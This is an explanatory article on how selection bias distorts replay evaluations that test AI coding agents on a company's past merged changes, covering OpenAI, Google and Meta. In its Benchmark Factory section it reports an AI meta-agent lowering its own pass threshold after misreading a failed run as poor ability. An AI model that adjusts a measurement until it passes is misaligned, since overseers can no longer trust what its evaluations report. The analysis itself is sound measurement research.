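# Selection biases in measuring automation with an organization's own past engineering work

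## What a replay of past work measures and how selection distorts it

A replay evaluation tests an AI system on engineering work that people have already done. The evaluator picks a change that a company's engineers once made to their software, restores the code to its state before that change, and asks an AI agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps) to make the change again. The agent's pass rate is the share of these tasks on which the grader accepts its result. A pass rate of 80% would show that AI could do 80% of the company's engineering only if AI does about as well on the work outside the test as on the work inside it, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

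### From request to merged change, and back again

Most engineering work begins with a request, such as a customer's crash report or a manager's request for a new feature. An engineer works out what the request involves, edits the code, and usually writes tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its behavior. The engineer then submits the edits as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the team's shared codebase. Colleagues review it and often ask for corrections, while an automated system runs the tests. Once a reviewer approves, the engineer merges the change into the codebase, which some companies call "landing" it, and everyone else builds on it.

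The repository, which stores the code and its history, now contains the new code, the exact state of the code just before the change, the tests, and often a link to the original request. In a replay, the evaluator restores the earlier code, hides the engineers' solution, and gives the agent a specification, meaning a written description of the required change. The agent explores the code and submits a patch (a set of edits), and a grader decides whether the patch succeeds. The grader may be hidden tests, a language model that compares the patch with the engineers' solution, or a human reviewer.

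*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) gives a small example. A pull request adds a check to a data-loading component so that the program no longer crashes when some descriptive data is missing. The evaluator turns this into a request to fix a bug in how the component parses the data. The request does not name the faulty function, so the agent has to search an older snapshot of the repository for it. The agent succeeds if its solution matches the historical change on the evaluator's chosen metric.

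Merged changes make attractive test material because somebody wanted each one and a working solution exists. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark on making code run faster, treats maintainers' review and acceptance of every change in it as implicit validation that the work was worth doing. But the features that make a change easy to replay also determine which changes are included. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system that turns pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub into tasks, admits only merged ones that explicitly resolve a written issue and edit test files. Such a system therefore misses work that had no written issue, included no tests or was never merged, even if it took an engineer a week.

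### Why anyone wants the number

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for a coding model released that December, says that a key goal is to find out if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. It presents a replay of employees' pull requests as a measure of progress towards that capability. The concern is self-improvement, because models that can do this job could help build their successors. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in this area is the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. That threshold refers to the whole job, which includes work that is never merged.

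Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies need to know whether human review is keeping pace with AI-generated output, and that policymakers may have to calibrate regulatory thresholds to the actual speed of automation. They also note that real research and development involves ambiguous goals, long time spans and coordination between projects, little of which benchmarks capture. A rising benchmark score can therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. To judge how far away it is, people need to know what share of the work AI can do, and the replay score looks very much like that share.

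### The automation share and the bias formula

The share in question can be defined exactly. Take all the hours that a company's engineers worked in a year and draw one at random. Let *s* be the probability that AI could do the piece of work to which that hour belongs, to an acceptable standard. Let *r* be the inclusion rate, the probability that this piece of work ends up in the evaluation. Write E[ ] for the average over all hours. Then

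automation share = E[s]

replay score = E[rs] / E[r]

The automation share averages success over everything. The replay score averages it too, but gives each hour a weight equal to its chance of getting into the test. (This supposes that the evaluator weights tasks by hours, which many do not.)

The gap between the two takes two lines to work out. By definition, the covariance of *r* and *s*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

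Cov(r, s) = E[rs] − E[r]E[s]

Add E[r]E[s] to both sides, divide by E[r], and subtract E[s]:

replay score − automation share = Cov(r, s) / E[r]

This expression is the selection bias of a replay, and survey statisticians know it well. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives it for online questionnaires, where *r* is the chance that a person takes part and *s* is whatever the survey asks about.

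The error from selection equals the covariance between a task's inclusion and AI's performance on it, divided by the average inclusion rate. If inclusion is unrelated to performance, the covariance is zero and the replay score is right on average, however few tasks the evaluator uses. If they are related, even a weak relationship can cause a large error when the test includes only a small share of the work.

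The formula does not include the number of tasks, so replaying thousands of changes does not by itself reduce the bias. Bethlehem compared an online questionnaire that about 170,000 Dutch people filled in during 2006 with the ordinary surveys of Statistics Netherlands. The questionnaire's respondents chose themselves and made up about 1.3% of Dutch adults, while the ordinary surveys use random samples and get answers from around 70% of the people they approach. The largest possible bias was about 13 times as large for the questionnaire as for the ordinary surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes how a large sample can produce a narrow margin of error around the wrong value, which readers mistake for accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length review of how to test and run coding agents, applies the same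 point to software: "More samples cannot repair a task distribution that excludes production work."

### A worked example

Suppose a company's engineers work 1,000 hours. All the figures here are invented, and they serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Kind of work | Hours | AI success rate | Hours AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged work that the evaluator can replay | 120 | 80% | 96 |
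| Other merged work | 280 | 50% | 140 |
| Abandoned work | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Work that produces no code | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| All work | 1,000 | 30.6% | 306 |

The evaluator replays the 120 hours in the first row and reports 80%. The true automation share is 30.6%.

The formula gives the full 49.4-point gap between 30.6% and 80%. Here *r* is 1 for the replayable hours and 0 for the rest, so E[r] is 0.12 and E[rs] is 0.096. The covariance is 0.096 − 0.12 × 0.306, or about 0.0593, and dividing it by 0.12 gives 0.494.

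Bethlehem gives a version of the formula that is easier to picture for a test that leaves some work out. The bias equals the excluded share of the work times the difference in success rate between included and excluded work. The evaluator has left out 88% of the hours. AI could do 210 of those 880 hours, or 23.9%, which is 56.1 points below the 80% rate for the included hours. Multiplying 56.1 by 0.88 again gives a bias of 49.4 points.

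If better tooling let the company replay every merged change, including the 280 hours that its current method can't handle, the score would fall from 80% to 59%, since AI could do 236 of the 400 merged hours. That would remove 21 points of the error. The remaining 28.4 points come from work that was never merged, so better replays of merged changes can't remove them. The 500 hours that produce no code account for 24.5 of those points (half of all the hours, times a difference of 49 points in success), and the 100 abandoned hours account for the other 3.9.

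### What follows if nothing is known about the rest

A real evaluator sees only the first row of the table and has to work out what 80% on 12% of the hours implies about the whole. Economists can answer this exactly with partial identification, which means finding every value the data allow before adding any assumption about what is missing. Manski (2026) explains the method in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

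The overall share is a weighted average of success on the included hours and success on the excluded ones:

E[s] = 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × (success on excluded hours)

The last term is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. The share could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if AI could do none of the excluded work, to 97.6%, if AI could do all of it. This interval is 88 points wide because the evaluator did not see 88% of the hours. Replaying ten times as many changes of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise but leave the interval about as wide.

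Narrowing that interval to a single figure of 80% requires assuming that the excluded work would have come out like the included work. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski argues that it is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passively observing a population. A merge history is data of that kind, because nobody chose at random which work to merge.

The company could also make weaker assumptions than that. Suppose it is willing to say that AI does no better on the excluded merged and abandoned work than on the replayed work, so at most 80%, and that AI could do at most 20% of the work that produces no code. The top of the range then falls from 97.6% to 50%. The range of 9.6% to 50% is still wide, but if these assumptions hold, it contains the true figure and excludes the 80% that the replay produced. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible,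 which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". But because the assumptions are explicit, someone can challenge a specific one, for instance by objecting that the excluded merged work includes trivial edits to documentation, which AI may do better than the rest. Having experts judge a modest random sample of the excluded hours by hand would narrow the range more than any number of further replays.

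### Counting tasks and counting hours

The formula so far weights work by the hours it took people. Most pass rates weight every task equally instead, and the choice of weighting can affect the result as much as selection does.

In another invented case, the evaluator manages to replay all 100 past tasks. Eighty of them took an engineer one hour each, and AI succeeds on 90% of these. The other 20 took sixteen hours each, and AI succeeds on 30%. By count, AI succeeds on 72 short tasks and 6 long ones, or 78% of the total. Weighted by the hours the engineer spent, its successes account for 72 of the 80 hours on short tasks and 96 of the 320 hours on long ones, which is 168 of 400 hours, or 42%.

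Both figures are correct. The first measures how often an agent would finish a task picked from the list. The second concerns labor, and it's the one needed for an automation share. Counting every task once gives each hour of a sixteen-hour task one sixteenth of the weight of an hour spent on a one-hour task. In the formula, this is a low inclusion rate for long work, so counting tasks pushes the score above the share wherever AI does worse on long tasks.

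AI systems have tended to do worse on long tasks. Chan and colleagues note that in early 2026 the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take expert programmers an hour and ten minutes. They recommend reporting the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate wherever human completion times exist. That length has since grown and will presumably keep growing, but a gap in success rates between short and long tasks can persist, and the distortion will last as long as the gap does.

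When the hours a task took are unknown, the size of the change can be a very poor substitute. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds test tasks from developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant. In the resulting benchmark, Harvest, the median change is 39 lines long, the mean is 698 and the largest is 77,879. That one change accounts for about 85% of all the lines in the 132 tasks, so a score weighted by lines would mostly depend on whether the agent passed that one task. The paper attributes the long tail to large changes written by AI agents, whose size is weak evidence of how long a person would have needed.

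### Which way the bias runs

The replay score in the worked example is too high, which is the error most people worry about. An evaluator needs tasks with a clear description and a way to check the result. AI plausibly also does best on these tasks, because the description gives the agent a clear goal and the check lets it test its own attempts. If so, dropping vague work leaves *r* higher where *s* is high, and the covariance is positive.

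For Meta's system, Jha and colleagues narrowed tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. They removed requests that tests can't assess, such as documentation edits, explanations of code and adjustments to how a screen looks. They also removed changes that had grown out of more than one conversation with the assistant, because the agent in the test would face an underspecified request, and changes that they could no longer cleanly undo in the current code. These filters make sense for building a reliable test, but a task that needed several rounds of conversation is probably harder than one that needed a single message. Every remaining task came from a session with an AI assistant that ended in a merged change, so an earlier AI system had usually already helped to do the work.

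Other features of a replay lower the score, sometimes by a lot. An engineer at the company knows the local conventions, remembers the last attempt, and can ask a colleague what the request means. The agent in a replay may get only a paragraph of text. When Jha and colleagues gave their agent files of developer-written conventions and project-specific knowledge, its solve rate rose by 6.4 percentage points in a basic setup with few tools. In a better-equipped setup, the same files gave no benefit and could slightly hurt performance. A low score can therefore reflect what the evaluator left out of the setup as well as what AI can do.

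Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench, the best-known public replay benchmark, is made from pull requests to open-source Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of its tasks that professional developers screened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found that 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests. Some tests required an implementation detail that the issue never mentioned, so they rejected working patches. Others accepted patches that did not meet the issue's requirements.

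Strictly speaking, a bad grader causes a different error from bad selection. The formula assumes that the evaluator observes true success *s*. If the grader reports some other value *g*, the total error is

Cov(r, s) / E[r] + E[r(g − s)] / E[r]

The added term is the grader's average error on the replayed tasks. It is negative when the tests reject good work and positive when they pass bad work. It can happen to cancel part of the selection bias, so a score may be close to the true value even though both the task selection and the grading are biased.

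Finally, some evaluators choose hard tasks on purpose. The engineers who wrote tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had instructions to combine two kinds of work in each task, such as improving speed while handling errors properly, because a task with only one is usually too easy. The organizers then selected for difficulty again. OpenAI keeps a set of 20 past problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. Such sets are useful for comparing models, since a test that every model passes can't reveal differences between them. But neither a low score on hard tasks nor a high score on easy ones is an estimate of the automation share. If the invented company kept only those replayable tasks on which AI succeeds 10% of the time, it would report 10%, which is about 20 points too low.

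The direction of the bias depends on how the evaluator built the test, and nobody can infer it from the score. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examined 2,487 tasks from five public collections and found measurable differences between every pair of collections. It advises teams to compare what an evaluation covers with the changes they have completed. This comparison would identify a test full of one-line bug fixes at a company that mostly does migrations. It can't detect the remaining bias, because completed changes are themselves a selected sample. At the invented company, a test that matched them perfectly would still give 59%.

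To find work that a replay misses altogether, an evaluator needs a description of the work from a source other than the code. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares benchmarks with work across the whole US economy by mapping 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto official occupational categories. It finds that the benchmarks focus heavily on programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work. A company could make a similar comparison using its own engineers' calendars.

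### Ranking models is an easier job

A company often wants something more modest from a replay. It has two models and wants to know which is better. A biased sample may be good enough for that, because much of the bias can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. For models A and B on the same tasks, the error in the difference between their scores is

Cov(r, s_A − s_B) / E[r]

Selection distorts the comparison between A and B when the test favors work on which A's lead is unusually large or small. A test made up entirely of easy tasks can still pick the right model if the model that is better overall is also better on easy tasks.

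Suppose the invented company had an older model that succeeded on 60% of the replayable work, 40% of the other merged work, 10% of the abandoned work and 5% of the work without code. The newer model would have both the higher replay score, 80% to 60%, and the higher true share, 30.6% to 21.9%. But the replay would show a gain of 20 points when the real gain was 8.7. Tracking replay scores from one model to the next can therefore overstate how fast automation is advancing.

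There is good evidence from another field that a sample too biased to estimate a level can still be useful for comparisons. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) checked a large Facebook-based survey against official records of first COVID-19 vaccinations. In India, the survey typically had 25,000 respondents at a time and overstated the vaccination rate by a median of 39 percentage points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of two people, by the paper's calculation. The same survey measured the change in the rate from one period to the next with a median error of 0.3 points, about as accurately as a random sample of 1,900 people. In the United States, it correctly showed that women were more likely than men to have had the vaccine, but it understated the difference.

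Something similar seems to hold for machine learning benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that absolute scores on ImageNet, a long-standing test of image classification, don't reliably carry over to other image tests. Rankings carry over better, because models that score higher on ImageNet also tend to score higher elsewhere. Jha and colleagues are similarly cautious with their Meta benchmark, on which five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The top three were within about a percentage point, less than the variation between repeated runs, so the researchers sorted the models into tiers and advised against choosing within the top tier on these scores alone.

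But a replay can also rank models in the wrong order. At the invented company, a third model might do slightly worse than the newest one on replayable work (75%), equally well on other merged work and abandoned work, and much better on work without code (30% instead of 10%). Its true share would be 40%, compared with 30.6% for the newest model, but the replay would rank it second. A company that chose between them by replay alone would pick the model that could do less of its work.

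Such reversals do happen. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) compares two systems that work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. One was ahead on four of five test sets from outside its training data but behind on the fifth, by 64.3 to 65.5, probably in part because the sets define the task differently. The paper argues that a ranking is still a measurement and needs the same checks as a score. Changing the grader can also change rankings, even when the models and their patches stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that when researchers added stricter tests to SWE-bench in 2025, they found 345 patches that the old tests had wrongly passed. Correcting the results changed 29 rankings.

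## Replay evaluations built inside companies

Companies that replay their own private code have an advantage over anyone who uses public repositories, since AI models have probably never seen the solutions. But nobody outside the company can check the sample. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) makes this criticism of closed benchmarks that AI vendors build from real coding sessions, such as CursorBench. Outsiders can't inspect the mix of tasks or rule out that it favors the vendor's own agent. The public therefore has to rely on what each company discloses about selection. OpenAI has published results across several generations of models, while Google and Meta have said more about how they picked their tasks.

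### OpenAI's pull requests

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that researches questions on the web, describes a replay called "OpenAI PRs". The agent starts from the code as it stood before an employee's pull request, works with command-line tools and Python, and succeeds only if every hidden test for that task passes. People wrote the prompts, the tests and some hints.

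Each of these steps excludes part of the company's work. Starting from pull requests excludes experiments that went nowhere and discussions about what to build. Grading with tests excludes work whose success is a matter of judgment or is clear only after a long training run. Because a person wrote the prompt with the finished change at hand, the agent never had to work out what needed changing, which can be a large part of a research engineer's job. OpenAI's descriptions of the test don't give the number of tasks, the rule for choosing them or the content of the hints, so an outsider can't estimate what share of the company's work could have been included.

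OpenAI ran the test without web browsing because it worried that internal code might leak onto the internet. This puts the agent at a disadvantage, since an engineer doing the same task could look things up online.

OpenAI reported that deep research beat o1, an earlier model, by 30%, which appears to mean percentage points. Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gave scores of 44% for o3 and 39% for o4-mini. Some of the differences between models had little to do with engineering skill. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly because it followed instructions poorly and made mistakes in the format for calling tools. OpenAI had also corrected the grading on a minority of tasks but reused older scores for o1 and GPT-4o, which it estimated might gain 1 to 5 points from the correction.

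OpenAI did not treat the 44% as the share of its engineering that o3 could do. In the same card, it placed o3 below its "High" threshold for self-improvement and called well-specified coding tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified "much simpler" than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant. It also described its results as probable lower bounds on capability, since better tools or prompting could raise them. That reasoning is fair for the tasks in the test, but it does not set a lower bound for the company's whole workload, where AI might succeed much less often than on pull requests that come with a written prompt and hints.

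### A new name and the same method

OpenAI still used the old name in December 2025, when it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2-Thinking. In the GPT-5.4 system card, from March 2026, OpenAI instead describes "Monorepo-Bench" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds many of a company's projects). It describes the three steps of the procedure in almost the same words as before, and people again wrote the prompts, tests and hints.

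OpenAI does not say whether Monorepo-Bench is OpenAI PRs renamed or a new test built by the same method. The description of OpenAI PRs concerns pull requests by OpenAI employees, while that of Monorepo-Bench concerns "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. OpenAI also changed its label for the capability from machine learning research to software engineering and research engineering, and dropped the remark about automating a research engineer's job from the test's description. Monorepo-Bench is most likely a successor to OpenAI PRs, but the tasks may differ, so it would be a mistake to combine the scores into one trend.

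| Release | Test | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 30% above o1 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 44% for o3, 39% for o4-mini |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2-Thinking |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly higher than comparison models |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly higher than comparison models |
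| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Neither | OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench |

### Near the ceiling, below the threshold

OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench because it was "becoming saturated", according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it barely separates them. OpenAI also judged in the card that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, the level of a mid-career research engineer. So its models could apparently redo most of the sampled changes without being able to do the job that produced them.

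This means at least that OpenAI does not treat the pass rate as the share of engineering work that AI can automate. If it did, a nearly saturated test would have implied that AI could do nearly all of that work.

It's harder to say how far below the pass rate the true share was. A model could handle 70% of an engineer's hours and still miss the threshold if the other 30% included deciding what to build. Test scores can also level off well below 100% when the remaining tasks are faulty, and OpenAI didn't give the pass rate. OpenAI also based its judgment about the threshold on a separate evaluation, in which GPT-5.6 solved only some of the hard bugs, and on the conclusion of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, that the strongest GPT-5.6 model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

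A replay of this kind is better at ruling automation out than at establishing it. The sampled pull requests are probably easier for AI than the rest of the company's work. If so, the pass rate is an upper limit on the automation share, apart from grading errors and handicaps such as the missing web access. In 2025, o3 failed more than half of the tasks despite prompts and hints, which was good evidence that it could not do a research engineer's job. A model that passes nearly all of them might still be unable to do the job.

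### Hard problems from the same company

OpenAI has also built tests from work that its staff found unusually hard. OpenAI-Proof Q&A contains 20 past problems that each delayed a major project. It got its name because every problem held up a team at OpenAI for more than a day. The model gets the code and the records of past runs and has to explain, for example, why performance dropped unexpectedly or why a training metric looked wrong. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 8.33%. In April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the best of the three models it compared was the older GPT-5.3-Codex, at 5.8%. Each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points, so the two best scores differ by about half a problem.

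In July OpenAI dropped this test as well. A review had found that some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions", which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't say how many. If 10 of the 20 problems were unsolvable, the best model's overall score of 8.33% would correspond to 16.7% on the solvable ones. If 15 were unsolvable, it would correspond to 33%.

A set of problems chosen because they took people a long time is especially likely to include some that cannot be solved from the code and logs alone. People may have needed a day because the answer depended on something else, such as a colleague's memory or a machine that is no longer available. A model given only those records then fails for a reason unrelated to its skill.

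The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation is less extreme. It uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to fix in research experiments, and it includes 6 tasks on rediscovering misaligned behavior or bad training environments. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, which was not significantly better than GPT-5.4's.

OpenAI also very roughly estimated how long each bug would have taken a researcher, and found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on longer tasks. For that analysis, OpenAI counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause. This standard is sensible for an assistant but too generous for measuring automation, since the researcher still has to finish the fix.

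OpenAI chose debugging because it expects it to be an "early bellwether" of research capability, since many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. Selecting work that OpenAI expects AI to master relatively early makes the evaluation a useful warning signal but a poor stand-in for the rest of the research, even though the individual bugs are hard.

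By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had three very different results for GPT-5.5. The model did well enough on Monorepo-Bench that the company soon retired the test, but it scored about 50% on the research bugs and at most 5.8% on the bottlenecks. All three sets consisted of work by OpenAI's own staff, yet a reader who took one result as the automation share would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which set it came from. The graders also differ, but most of the spread presumably comes from which work is in each set.

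OpenAI adopted a suite of five evaluations with GPT-5.6 and describes only one of them, the debugging evaluation, as reusing problems its staff had already solved. The others test the model on tasks such as speeding up a small training run or writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware.

### Google's internal bugs

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of its bug selection. The researchers tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from the company's internal issue tracker. They write that a random sample would be "useful for population comparisons" but would give little signal for improving the agent, so they chose not to use one. An automation share is a population quantity, so they deliberately gave up estimating it to get a better development tool.

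| Stage | What a bug needed to stay in | What this removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bugs | A status of "fixed", a written description, and exactly one patch for one bug | Open bugs, bugs that took several patches, reports from outside Google |
| Checkable fixes | Changes to testable kinds of file; for bugs that people reported, changes to both source code and a test file | Fixes to web page layouts, database queries and settings; fixes that came without tests |
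| Automated filters | A patch of under 150 lines, no images or video, no link to the platform for long-running tests | Large fixes, bugs that someone showed in a screenshot, bugs that need slow tests |
| Manual curation | Tests that reliably fail before the fix and pass after it; no name or value that the agent would have to guess | Bugs with unreliable tests, fixes whose tests demanded one particular wording |

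The last of these rules makes grading fairer by removing tests that a good fix would fail for using a different name. Most of the others remove work that is awkward for the agent or the evaluator.

The 150-line size limit probably removed far more than a tenth of the fixes that had reached that point in the filtering. Rondon and colleagues say that 150 lines is the 90th percentile of bug fixes across a broad set of internal patches. But they also sampled 2,000 fixes from the second stage of their filtering, and only about 40% of those were under 100 lines. For 150 lines to be the 90th percentile of that sample too, half of its fixes would have to be between 100 and 150 lines long, which seems unlikely.

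The agent, Passerine, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so the success rates are long out of date, but the contrast between two kinds of bug is still informative. Automated tools reported 100 of the 178 bugs, and people reported the other 78. Passerine got 20 attempts at each bug. At least one attempt passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of the human-reported ones. When the researchers read the patches, they found at least one that did the same thing as the engineers' fix for 43% and 17.9% of the bugs, respectively.

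Part of the difference comes from the reports. An automated report includes details such as the commands that reproduce the failure, while a person may write only a few lines about what went wrong. When the agent produced no passing patch, it had edited the right file in 53.8% of cases for machine-reported bugs, compared with 3.5% for human-reported ones.

This is fairly direct evidence that AI does better on work with a precise description and a ready-made check, which is the kind that evaluators' filters favor. The human-reported bugs in this comparison had already passed every filter in the table, so that agent may well have done worse on the bugs that the filters removed.

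Any overall figure also depends on the mix of bugs. The researchers chose 100 bugs of one kind and 78 of the other, and pooling them gives a valid fix for about 32%. If people had reported nine in ten of the bugs, the same success rates would give about 20%. Rondon and colleagues sensibly report the groups separately. Even those figures describe the best of 20 attempts, so a company using the agent would have to find the good patch among the others.

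Private code can also differ from public code in ways that affect the score. In the sample of 2,000 Google fixes, only 18% had a description with two or more words that looked like names from the code, compared with roughly 60% in SWE-bench. An agent can use such names to decide where to search. Google's fixes also touched more files and were more spread out within them. A SWE-bench score may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's performance on Google's code, even before accounting for what Google's own filters removed.

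### Coding sessions at Meta

The Harvest benchmark at Meta contains 132 tasks drawn from developers' sessions with an AI assistant. An evaluator can usually restore and run an old version of a small public project, but Jha and colleagues explain that this often fails at Meta because the search services index only the latest code and old tools expire after 30 to 365 days. They instead start from the current codebase and undo only one change.

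A past change can be undone only if nobody has since built on it in a way that conflicts with removing it. As engineers edit the surrounding code, changes drop out of the benchmark, so the team has to keep adding recent ones. The benchmark probably underrepresents changes that other work came to depend on, though the researchers don't measure this. For example, a self-contained fix is easier to undo than a new foundation for a product that colleagues have spent months building on.

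Jha and colleagues did measure the effect of other filters. Their first version ran the tests early and then checked whether each test was relevant to the change, which left 108 tasks. Their second version checked relevance first and left 132 tasks, including 95 of the original 108. More than a quarter of the final benchmark therefore depended on the order of these two steps. The second version kept all of the first version's fixes to types, builds and code style, but only 60% of its tasks that removed unused code. Deleting unused code seldom makes a failing test pass, so even a carefully built benchmark will miss much of this work if it requires every task to make a failing test pass.

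The researchers used an AI classifier to select requests that tests could assess. Two of them checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found that it had rejected 10 of the 57 requests they considered testable and admitted 3 of the 43 they did not. Some of its mistakes were on simple requests, such as "Can you add some logs", which it classified as an investigation rather than a code change. The researchers accept wrong rejections because they only shrink the benchmark. That is true when comparing models, but an estimate of the share of work that can be automated also depends on which tasks the classifier removes.

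Harvest includes only sessions in which the developer wrote a single prompt and gave no further feedback. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. In a third of the paper's 4,782 sessions, which came from software engineers using JetBrains programming tools, the user sent at least three messages. In these longer sessions, people moved between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing and restructuring. Three public collections of long sessions had clearly different patterns, so there is no single realistic mix of activities that every company could copy.

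Jha and colleagues rightly say that their solve rates apply to the "verified, testable slice of production work", not to everything that developers ask of the assistant. That slice probably leans towards cleaner and better-specified tasks.

### Benchmark Factory

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta project, which automates the choice of tasks. An AI "meta-agent" builds benchmarks from a team's merged changes and revises them until they meet certain conditions. Human reviewers check every benchmark it accepts.

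The meta-agent first writes a query that selects changes from the company's records by criteria such as size or date. For each change, the model under test receives the title and summary and works on the code as it stood just before the change. The researchers built benchmarks for five groups of developers whose changes had no suitable tests on record, so GPT-5.5 graded each of the model's patches from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the engineers' patch. A score at or above a threshold counted as a pass.

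In most of the benchmarks, four Claude models attempted the tasks. The researchers had sorted them beforehand into a top, a middle and a bottom tier, based on release order and public results. Two conditions then decided whether the benchmark was acceptable:

- Every model had to pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than any model in a lower tier.
- Every model's pass rate had to be between 10% and 85%, so that there was room to tell models apart.

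If a candidate benchmark fails, the meta-agent tries repairs in a fixed order. It rewrites the query, changes how the tasks are presented, fixes technical faults and looks for defective tasks. It may move the pass threshold only after trying these repairs. It can't change the grader or the expected order of the models without evidence from outside the benchmark, because otherwise it could meet the conditions by adjusting the measurement. After five failed rounds, it rejects the benchmark and hands it to a person.

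In the first round of the second group's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap too small for the 5-point rule. To repair the benchmark, the meta-agent rewrote the query to ask for larger changes, with at least 50 lines across three to six files, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. Opus 4.7 then passed 67% and Sonnet 4.6 passed 59%, and the benchmark was acceptable.

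In the early version of the loop, one model scored 0% because somebody had entered its name incorrectly. The meta-agent attributed the score to poor ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. The researchers later withdrew the resulting benchmark, and they now require a check that the runs worked before anyone interprets a score.

If the loop keeps revising a benchmark until the stronger models win, their winning proves little. Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze the accepted benchmarks, drew new tasks with the same queries, and tested models that had played no part in building the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.9). GPT-5.5 was ahead in four of the five groups. It was also the grader and might have favored its own patches, but such favoritism can't explain why Opus 4.7 scored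 higher when it used more reasoning effort (60.6% versus 54.4%). When the researchers shuffled results so that no model was really better than another, a randomly drawn benchmark met the conditions within five tries in at most 1.4% of simulations.

The ordering rule requires newer models to score higher, so it can still hide cases where an older one is better. On the first candidate benchmark for the fifth group, the older, bottom-tier model scored higher than a middle-tier one in two rounds and again on separate tasks, so the team rejected the benchmark. The reversal may have been chance, or the older model may have been better on those five projects. A later benchmark for the same group passed, but the team had changed the line-up of models by then, so it never tested that pair again.

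Shahidi and colleagues also had three engineers review 30 randomly chosen tasks, with one engineer per task. On a scale from 1 to 3, the engineers rated the quality of the tasks 2.3 on average and the grader's verdicts 2.6. They rated 6 of the 30 tasks poor. Of 58 verdicts, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a solution to a task whose description omitted details contained in the original patch. Counting those five as passes would raise the pass rate in this small sample by about 9 percentage points. The reviewers saw the grader's reasoning and the names of the models, which may have made them more lenient towards the grader's verdicts.

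### Why these pass rates rank models but don't measure automation

Benchmark Factory may be a good way to choose between models, but its pass rates can't serve as an automation share because the method partly determines them in advance. The upper limit on the pass rate for an accepted benchmark is 85%, so no accepted benchmark can show a model passing 95% of a team's changes, even if it does.

In the third and fourth groups, the models were already in the right order, but the best one's pass rate exceeded the limit. The meta-agent raised the pass threshold from 60 to 75, which lowered the pass rates. For the fourth group, it applied the new threshold to the grader's existing scores, so the pass rate fell even though the patches and tasks were the same. This does not harm comparisons between models, but the lower pass rate does not reflect a change in how much work AI could do.

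The limit also excludes easy work. To check that their conditions would reject a bad benchmark, the researchers built one from changes of one to five lines in a single file. The four models passed between 91% and 95% of these changes, and the benchmark failed the conditions. It was useless for telling models apart, but small edits are part of what engineers do. Suppose 60% of a team's merged changes are this small, and the best model passes 95% of them and 67% of the larger ones. It would pass about 84% of all the changes, but would score 67% on a benchmark built from the larger ones. In this case selection makes AI look worse at merged work than it is. Weighting by hours would shrink the difference, since small edits usually take less time.

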